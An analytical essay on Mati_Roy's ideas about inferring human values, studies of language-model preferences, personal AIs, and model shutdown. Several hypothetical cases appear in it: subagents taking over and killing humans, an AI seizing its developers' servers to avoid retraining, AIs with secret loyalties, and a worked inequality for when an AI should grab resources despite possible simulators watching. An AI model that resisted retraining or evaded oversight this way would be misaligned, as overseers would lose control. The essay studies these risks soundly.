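They compare their result to Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be without a further assumption. Here the observer has to add "normative assumptions" about what counts as rational behaviour and which values are likely. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want, but they don't share all of them. Some common choices between gambles break the standard rules of rational choice, and when researchers asked people which choices were rational, the answers differed. Some people changed their minds after hearing an argument.

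### Five ways to find out what someone values

Roy coined the term "value downloading" for the problem of finding out what humans value, as opposed to value loading, which means building chosen values into an AI. In Mati_Roy's comments on the cat classifier, Roy lists five possible approaches and warns that the list is probably too simple:

1. Look directly in the brain. This assumes that values exist there in a form that someone can recognise. Roy adds that it may require solving the symbol-grounding problem, the question of how a pattern in a brain comes to stand for something in the world. Steven Byrnes once asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a rule for turning brain states into beliefs, preferences and biases.
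2. Find the planner by studying how the system works inside, then use the planner and the behaviour to infer the values. This assumes that only one set of values fits both. If the planner ignores its reward, all of them do.
3. Make a few assumptions about the errors people tend to make, and use them to infer the planner from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann hope for something like this. Watching more behaviour can't show whether the assumptions are right.
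4. Improve the agent until its planner is flawless, then see what it does. Roy puts the sharper cat picture here. This assumes that the improvements leave the agent's values alone.
5. Ask the agent. Roy suggests, with a question mark, that answering might not require any planning. But an answer is an action like any other, so a bad planner can distort it. People also lie, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values.

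Combining these methods is probably the best anyone can do, since an error in one may show up as a conflict with another. For example, someone who says they want to quit smoking, and does quit once a drug removes the craving, has given two kinds of evidence that they value quitting.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

Researchers have mostly studied the values of language models by asking the models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, showing each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome a utility, a score with some random variation, set so that the higher-scoring outcome in a pair was usually the one the model had chosen.

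In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles a quarter of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

Some of the preferences were alarming. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright. So asking a model what it values can give a different answer than inferring its values from its choices.

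The choices may also reflect beliefs. In another test, models chose between $1,000 now and various amounts paid up to five years later. GPT-4o discounted later money along a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. Mazeika and colleagues take such curves to mean that models give considerable weight to the long term. But a model that gave every date equal weight would also prefer money now if it assigned the later payment a lower chance of arriving, so the test can't separate Roy's two discounts.

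Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple probes to predict utilities from the models' internal activity. The probes worked better in larger models. But the researchers trained them on the models' own choices, so the probes show that the models represent something that predicts those choices, which might be a value, a belief or a mixture of both.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, designed a harder test. They took outcomes from the same list and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, strengthening one feature at each step to make the outcome more attractive. They kept 100 ladders and had models compare each version with 30 outcomes from outside its ladder. A model that prefers version five to version four should choose version five at least as often against the same outside outcome. Across 16 model configurations, this pattern held all the way up the ladder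 in only 59.5% of cases on average, and the best configuration reached 80.1%. Yet when models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

The 59.5% sounds worse than it is, because a single small dip fails a ladder. A model that got each of the six steps right 92% of the time would pass only about 61% of ladders. But the test is also too easy in one respect, because a model whose choices didn't depend on the rung would have a flat win rate and pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest but was the least likely to show a statistically detectable trend from the bottom of the ladder to the top.

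Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise alone doesn't explain the failures, because it would affect all subjects equally. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of cases about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. The study also found no clear benefit from size, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had found that larger models were more coherent. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1% without and 74.3% with.

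Wording can have a much larger effect. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models took part in a vote that set their own interests against the group's. They chose option B 4.3% of the time under one wording and 68.8% under a logically equivalent one. The result of the vote depended on how many others chose the same option, so the wording may have changed what the models expected the others to do. The difference may therefore be weaker evidence against stable values than it appears.

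Even a stable preference may not motivate a model to do anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models and could predict 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to try hard, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better.

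Roy's distinction suggests another explanation for this result. An incentive works only if you want the prize and believe that your effort will help you win it, and the models may not have believed that the sponsor existed. But when Zhou and Ackerman offered to fund something harmful, the judges preferred the resulting work only 40.5% of the time, so the models did not ignore the sponsor completely. They may have been reacting to the harmful words rather than to the offer, though, since developers train models to avoid harmful requests.

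Earlier work that Zhou and Ackerman cite found that models' preferences did match the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused. So far, a model's stated preferences seem to be better predictors of what it will choose or recommend than of how hard it will work.

### Trading prayers for cryonics

People with different values can sometimes both gain from a deal. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul, who gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it. Ord calls this moral trade because their different moral views make the deal possible.

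In a note labelled "a thought I just had", Roy accepted moral trade, in which people with different values make an exchange, but doubted that people with different beliefs could make a similar "epistemic trade". Roy then thought of a case that seemed to work while replying to a commenter. An atheist and a religious believer have the same values and care about everyone's welfare, but only the believer expects an afterlife. The atheist agrees to pray for the rest of their life, and in exchange the believer signs up for cryonics.

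Roy gives no numbers, so suppose that both put the value of a very long and happy future life at 1,000 and the burden of each side of the deal at 10. The believer thinks that prayer would give the atheist an extra 50% chance of heaven and that cryonics is useless. The atheist thinks that cryonics would give the believer a 5% chance of a long second life and that prayer is useless.

| | Atheist's estimate | Believer's estimate |
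|---|---|---|
| The atheist prays | 0 | 50% × 1,000 = 500 |
| The believer signs up for cryonics | 5% × 1,000 = 50 | 0 |
| Cost to both | −20 | −20 |
| Total | +30 | +480 |

Neither would do their part alone, because each thinks it would waste 10, but both expect to gain if they each do their part. The value of a long life and the costs are the same in both columns, and only the probabilities differ. If the atheist adopted the believer's probabilities, they would start praying without asking for anything in return. Victoria and Paul, by contrast, could agree on every fact about farms and poverty and still want to trade.

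The deal between the atheist and the believer is therefore not moral trade by Ord's definition. It is closer to buying and selling shares, which Ord notes often happens only because people have different beliefs about what a share will be worth.

The two traders exchange actions and keep their beliefs. Roy also considered whether people could trade beliefs. Suppose two people each think their own picture of the world is 95% right and the other's is 50% right, and both would rate some compromise at 94%. Roy concluded that the compromise still isn't the best choice for either of them, since each would give up a slightly better picture. But if they have to vote or work together, each might gladly lose one point of accuracy to raise the other from 50% to 94%.

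Such a bargain is hard to keep because the atheist can decide to pray, but can't decide to believe in God because a contract requires it. If heaven is open only to sincere believers, the atheist's prayers are worth nothing to the other side, so the original deal fails too.

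## Which values an AI should serve, and how copied minds should be treated

Even if engineers could find out what any person values and build an AI that pursues it, they would still have to decide whose values to build in. Roy has approached this question in several ways and has also asked what people would owe to minds they can copy and edit.

### An AI for everyone

In a note on LessWrong, Mati_Roy imagines AIs that are barely more capable than a human, barely cheaper to run, and pursue whatever values their owners choose. *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* gives one reason to expect that people could control AIs in this way. Judging an action is usually easier than thinking of it, so people could train an AI slightly smarter than themselves, then use it to help align an even smarter one. *Guardian Angels* (2026) proposes personal language models that emulate a user's values, to make the user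 more productive and protect them from other powerful models.

Roy then reasons as follows:

1. Some people will think it unwise to sell such AIs to everyone. But each company profits by selling them, and the companies can't all agree to stop. They will also have got there gradually, after selling AIs just below human level.
2. Most buyers give their AI control of everything they own. It decides how much the owner spends, how much to invest and whether to run more copies of itself.
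3. People might prefer a world in which every AI served the combined values of humanity. But while other people's AIs serve their owners, nobody wants to go first.
4. Money now buys intelligence, and intelligence makes money.

Because of the last step, equal access to the technology wouldn't lead to equal influence. Suppose one person starts with a hundred times another's wealth, and the richer person's AI earns 10% a year while the poorer person's earns 5%. After 30 years, the richer person has about four hundred times the poorer person's wealth.

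Roy sees three possible outcomes. People might solve their coordination problems easily and reach utopia. They might coordinate no better than they do today and still reach an "Okay Outcome". Or competition might ruin everyone. Roy is not confident that we would get either of the first two.

In the ruinous outcome, AIs gain an advantage by creating subagents, helper AIs with different goals, such as gathering money and computing power as fast as possible. Money and computing power are useful for almost any purpose, so even an AI that cares about its owner has a reason to build helpers that don't. The subagents soon take over and kill all humans, and the owners whose AIs held back die slightly sooner. With made-up numbers for how well things go for you, the choice looks like this:

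| | Other AIs hold back | Other AIs compete |
|---|---|---|
| Your AI holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Your AI competes | 12 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Your AI does better by competing, whatever the other AIs do, but if every AI competes, everyone gets 1 when they could have had 10.

Roy also describes a version in which no AI is misaligned. According to the aestivation hypothesis, advanced civilisations save their energy until the universe is colder, when the same energy allows more computation. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković estimated in 2017 that waiting could multiply total computation by 10^30. But anyone who starts early can take what the others are saving, so people might burn the energy early or waste it in wars. Other physicists dispute the estimate, but the same problem arises whenever people share a resource that would yield more if everyone waited, as fishing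 fleets do.

Seb Krier, who leads policy development and strategy at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful about personal AIs. Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, which *Personal-Values Alignment Tech* quotes, imagines each person with a tireless AI advocate that negotiates for them. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can settle conflicts over harms such as pollution by bargaining if the costs of bargaining are low enough. AIs could make those costs very low.

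Easy bargaining would help with Roy's problem if the AIs could make binding contracts. In the table, a penalty of 3 for competing would be enough to make holding back the better choice whatever the others do. Competing would then yield 9 instead of 12 when the others hold back, and −2 instead of 1 when they compete. But someone would have to be able to collect the penalty from every AI, including the richest.

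### Keeping the power in one place

Roy concludes that it might be better to keep the intelligence concentrated than to hand it out, and to use some mechanism for combining people's values to decide what it does. Roy compares this to helping a poor country whose residents struggle to organise. If they need research on a local disease, a donor could fund it directly instead of giving each resident a share of the money and hoping they pool it. Roy acknowledges that the donor would still have to work out what the residents want.

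Roy's main reason for starting with a pool is that people might be unable to gather power again after distributing it. But distributing it later might also be impossible, because whoever controls the pool can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, with AIs loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into AIs that appear to serve everybody. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AIs that are extremely good at planning, hacking or designing weapons. A single pool creates the third danger by design and makes the other two worse, since one secret loyalty would be enough to give someone control of all the pooled power.

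Leaving power distributed has dangers beyond those in Roy's note. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without any coup. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers, and this pressure weakens as AIs take over those roles. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, goes further and treats mass unemployment and extinction as basically one issue. The owners in Roy's story would still have investments, but their property rights would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Pooling wouldn't remove this danger, because the people running a central pool wouldn't need the public either.

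*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dangers of many interacting AIs into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The ruinous competition Roy describes is a kind of conflict. Collusion is the opposite problem, in which AIs cooperate in ways that harm people, for example by fixing prices. The table omits collusion because it is based on the assumption that cooperation between AIs is always good for their owners.

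I would not accept Roy's conclusion on this argument alone, because the prisoner's dilemma only requires a shared power to enforce agreements.

 一 Such a power could leave most decisions with individuals, and several institutions could share it so that no single group controlled it.

A pool also needs a way to combine values, which Roy doesn't specify. Voting can fail even when everyone is honest. Suppose three equal groups disagree about whether to settle a distant galaxy, study it or leave it alone:

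| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Settle | Study | Leave alone |
| B | Study | Leave alone | Settle |
| C | Leave alone | Settle | Study |

Two thirds of people prefer settling to studying, two thirds prefer studying to leaving alone, and two thirds prefer leaving alone to settling. Whichever of the three the AI chooses, two thirds of people would prefer one of the others. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's preferences based only on their rankings can satisfy a few modest fairness conditions at once.

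An AI could instead add up how strongly people want things. This would suit Roy, who accepted the description "more a sort of preference utilitarian" in a May 2020 exchange among Mati_Roy's quick takes. A preference utilitarian judges outcomes by how well they satisfy preferences. But the AI would need to compare the strength of different people's desires. It would also need a rule about copied minds, or anyone could gain influence by copying a mind that agreed with them.

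### An AI that may want anything but may not attack

Roy proposes, as a "crazy idea", a deontological Libertarian AI. It would follow the libertarian rule against aggression toward people or their property, and the rule would be deontological, meaning that it holds however much good breaking it would do. Roy suggests that such an AI might be "not that bad" whatever its other goals were. Developers would then have to get only this rule right and would not have to choose which values the AI serves.

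Roy adds that harmful side effects, such as pollution, should count as aggression too. A commenter replies that merely existing has a harmful side effect, because every agent competes for limited resources. The AI could then do nothing unless somebody decided which kinds of competition count as aggression.

Mati_Roy has proposed measuring the side effects of new buildings by the change in the value of nearby property and making the builder pay the owners. An AI under a similar rule could do anything as long as it could afford to compensate the owners. Tenants and wild animals would get nothing, since they own no property.

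Absolute bans also work badly for risky actions, as the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006. Suppose an AI has a million drone deliveries to make, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a bystander. If the rule forbids any risk of killing, the AI can't make even one delivery. If the rule allows risks that small, the AI can make all million deliveries, even though the chance that at least one person dies is about 63%.

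In September 2020, Mati_Roy described a moral view that is less strict than deontology. Someone who holds it cares much more about harm they personally cause than about other harm. They wouldn't eat meat even if doing so would turn ten other people vegan, but they might eat honey now if strict abstinence would later make them give in and eat meat. Roy wondered whether most people who call themselves deontologists would prefer this view.

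Minimising its own aggression over time would be a riskier rule for an AI than a strict ban on aggression. Suppose the AI expects its developers to retrain it into something violent. A strict ban would stop it from seizing their servers, but an AI that only wants to minimise its aggression over time may seize them to prevent worse aggression later.

The commenter's main objection was that a libertarian AI could send out self-copying probes and claim every unowned planet, leaving humans with Earth, the Moon and possibly Mars. It could refuse to trade, destroy any human ship that entered its territory and turn the rest of the universe into paperclips. The commenter argued that libertarianism would count all this as fair because nobody was using those planets.

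Some libertarians would disagree. John Locke held that people may claim unowned land only if they leave "enough, and as good" for others, and an AI that took nearly everything would break that condition. But Robert Nozick's weaker version mainly requires that the claim not make others worse off, and the AI could answer that humans had never used the planets.

Roy replied that we could divide the universe among existing beings before creating the AI. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated in 2013 that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about four billion galaxies. Eight billion people would then get half a galaxy each.

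Such a division would stop the AI from claiming everything on its first day, but Roy doesn't explain who counts as an existing being. A child born the next day would own nothing. Roy would presumably want shares for people in cryonic storage, but animals and mind clones are harder cases. Owners would also need some way to defend galaxies they could never visit. Many people might sell half a galaxy for a comfortable retirement, so an AI that bargained well could still end up with almost everything.

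Even on Earth, an AI that never attacked anyone could buy up farmland and let people starve. The LessWrong post *Alignment* considers a similar case, in which an AI obeys all laws, accumulates wealth and starves everyone. It proposes that an AI should do what its creators would have wanted, which rules out starving everyone because no reasonable person would want that. But the AI would then have to find out what people want, a problem Roy's libertarian AI was supposed to avoid.

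### Forty-five paperclips

Another way to make an AI's values less dangerous is to give it small goals. In box 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an AI that wants only forty-five virtual paperclips. If it thinks it is probably in a simulation that rewards good behaviour, it may cooperate with humans even when it could take over the world.

Small goals matter here because a simulation can satisfy them completely. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could make far more in a real universe, so it may act as if its world is real even when it thinks this is unlikely. An AI that wants only forty-five paperclips would value success in a simulation as much as success outside one.

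Roy replies that this depends on whether the goal must last. An AI that wants its paperclips to exist for as long as possible will try either to keep the simulation running or to escape from it. Roy thinks it would try to keep the simulation running by not taking over its universe, perhaps because a larger civilisation takes more resources to simulate. But a goal that must last is not really small, since protecting forty-five paperclips for a trillion years could take a lot of resources.

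Roy argues that if the AI needs to make the paperclips only once, it has "nothing to lose" afterwards by gradually taking over the universe. It also has something to gain, because it might have miscounted, and more resources would let it check its work more thoroughly and correct any mistake. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom similarly argues that an AI with a limited goal might never stop checking whether it had succeeded.

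But the doubt that gives the AI something to gain also gives it something to lose. If it has failed and the simulators switch it off for grabbing resources, it can't fix the mistake. Suppose that by behaving well it would find and fix a mistake 90% of the time. By grabbing resources it would do so 99% of the time in a real world, but never in a simulation that punishes grabbing. If s is the probability that it is in such a simulation, grabbing is better only when:

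0.99 × (1 − s) > 0.90

This is true when s is below about 9%. How much the AI doubts its first attempt doesn't affect the choice, as long as it has some doubt, because both options help only if that attempt failed. If it has no doubt, it has nothing to gain or lose.

Bostrom's argument therefore still holds if the AI takes the threat of punishment seriously; otherwise, Roy's worry applies. The AI might also avoid punishment by taking resources gradually, which would make taking them more attractive. Developers would be relying on the AI's guess about who, if anyone, is watching.

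### Clones that don't mind dying

Mind clones are copies of a person's mind that run separately from the original. In a note about them, Roy asks whether it is fine to shut them down if somebody has edited them not to mind. Shutting them down wouldn't violate their preferences, but Roy says it "still feels icky".

The discomfort makes sense given Roy's other views. A preference utilitarian has no obvious objection to shutting down a willing clone, but someone who values life for its own sake does. Roy also wonders how similar a clone can be to the original after such a large change to its values.

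Editing clones so that they don't mind dying would also let you work out that you aren't a clone, because you do mind. Roy asks whether this works when you aren't thinking about death. Suppose there are nine edited clones and one original, all with the same memories. While you are thinking about something else, you should put the chance that you are a clone at 90%. If the editing always works, that chance falls to zero once you notice that you don't want to die.

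A commenter argued that people should have almost total authority over how their own minds develop, so a clone that accepts shutdown after reflection should be free to choose it. The commenter added that creating the clone might still be wrong, especially if the person it was copied from objects, and that an editor could guarantee the clone's acceptance by editing its mind thoroughly enough. Acceptance on reflection is then weak evidence that the edit was not wrong, since the edit also produced the reflection.

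Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza raised a similar problem in 2020 by imagining a conscious space probe whose designers make it happy to die by flying into the Sun. They argued that designers should give such minds a proper sense of their own worth. On that view, the editor wrongs the clone by making it care too little about its life, even if it never complains.

In another note, Roy worries that if people constantly copy, modify and delete AI minds, they may come to see human life as less sacred and treat human minds the same way. The clones' consent wouldn't remove this danger, because the danger comes from the habits of the people who delete them.

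Immanuel Kant made the same argument about cruelty to animals. The evidence on comparable cases is mixed. A 2009 study by Amy Fitzgerald and colleagues found that US counties with more slaughterhouse workers had higher arrest rates, including for violent crime, even compared with counties with similar industries. But in 2019, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein found no link between violent video games and aggressive behaviour among British teenagers. Players know nobody dies in a game, so Roy's worry may depend on whether people believe the AIs they delete have minds.

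AI companies already have to decide what to do with old models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every Claude model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so storing them is closer to cryonic storage than to death, without the damage cryonics causes. Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it did not commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, Anthropic kept it available to paying users and gave it a newsletter, because it had expressed a wish to keep sharing its thoughts.

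OpenAI responded to users' preferences instead. It restored GPT-4o in August 2025 after users complained about losing it, then removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

Anthropic's interviews have the same weakness as asking an edited clone. The company trains Claude not to undermine people's ability to shut it down, so a calm answer about retirement may just reflect that training. But Roy's clone comes from a person who wanted to live, and nobody has shown that a language model had that wish before training.
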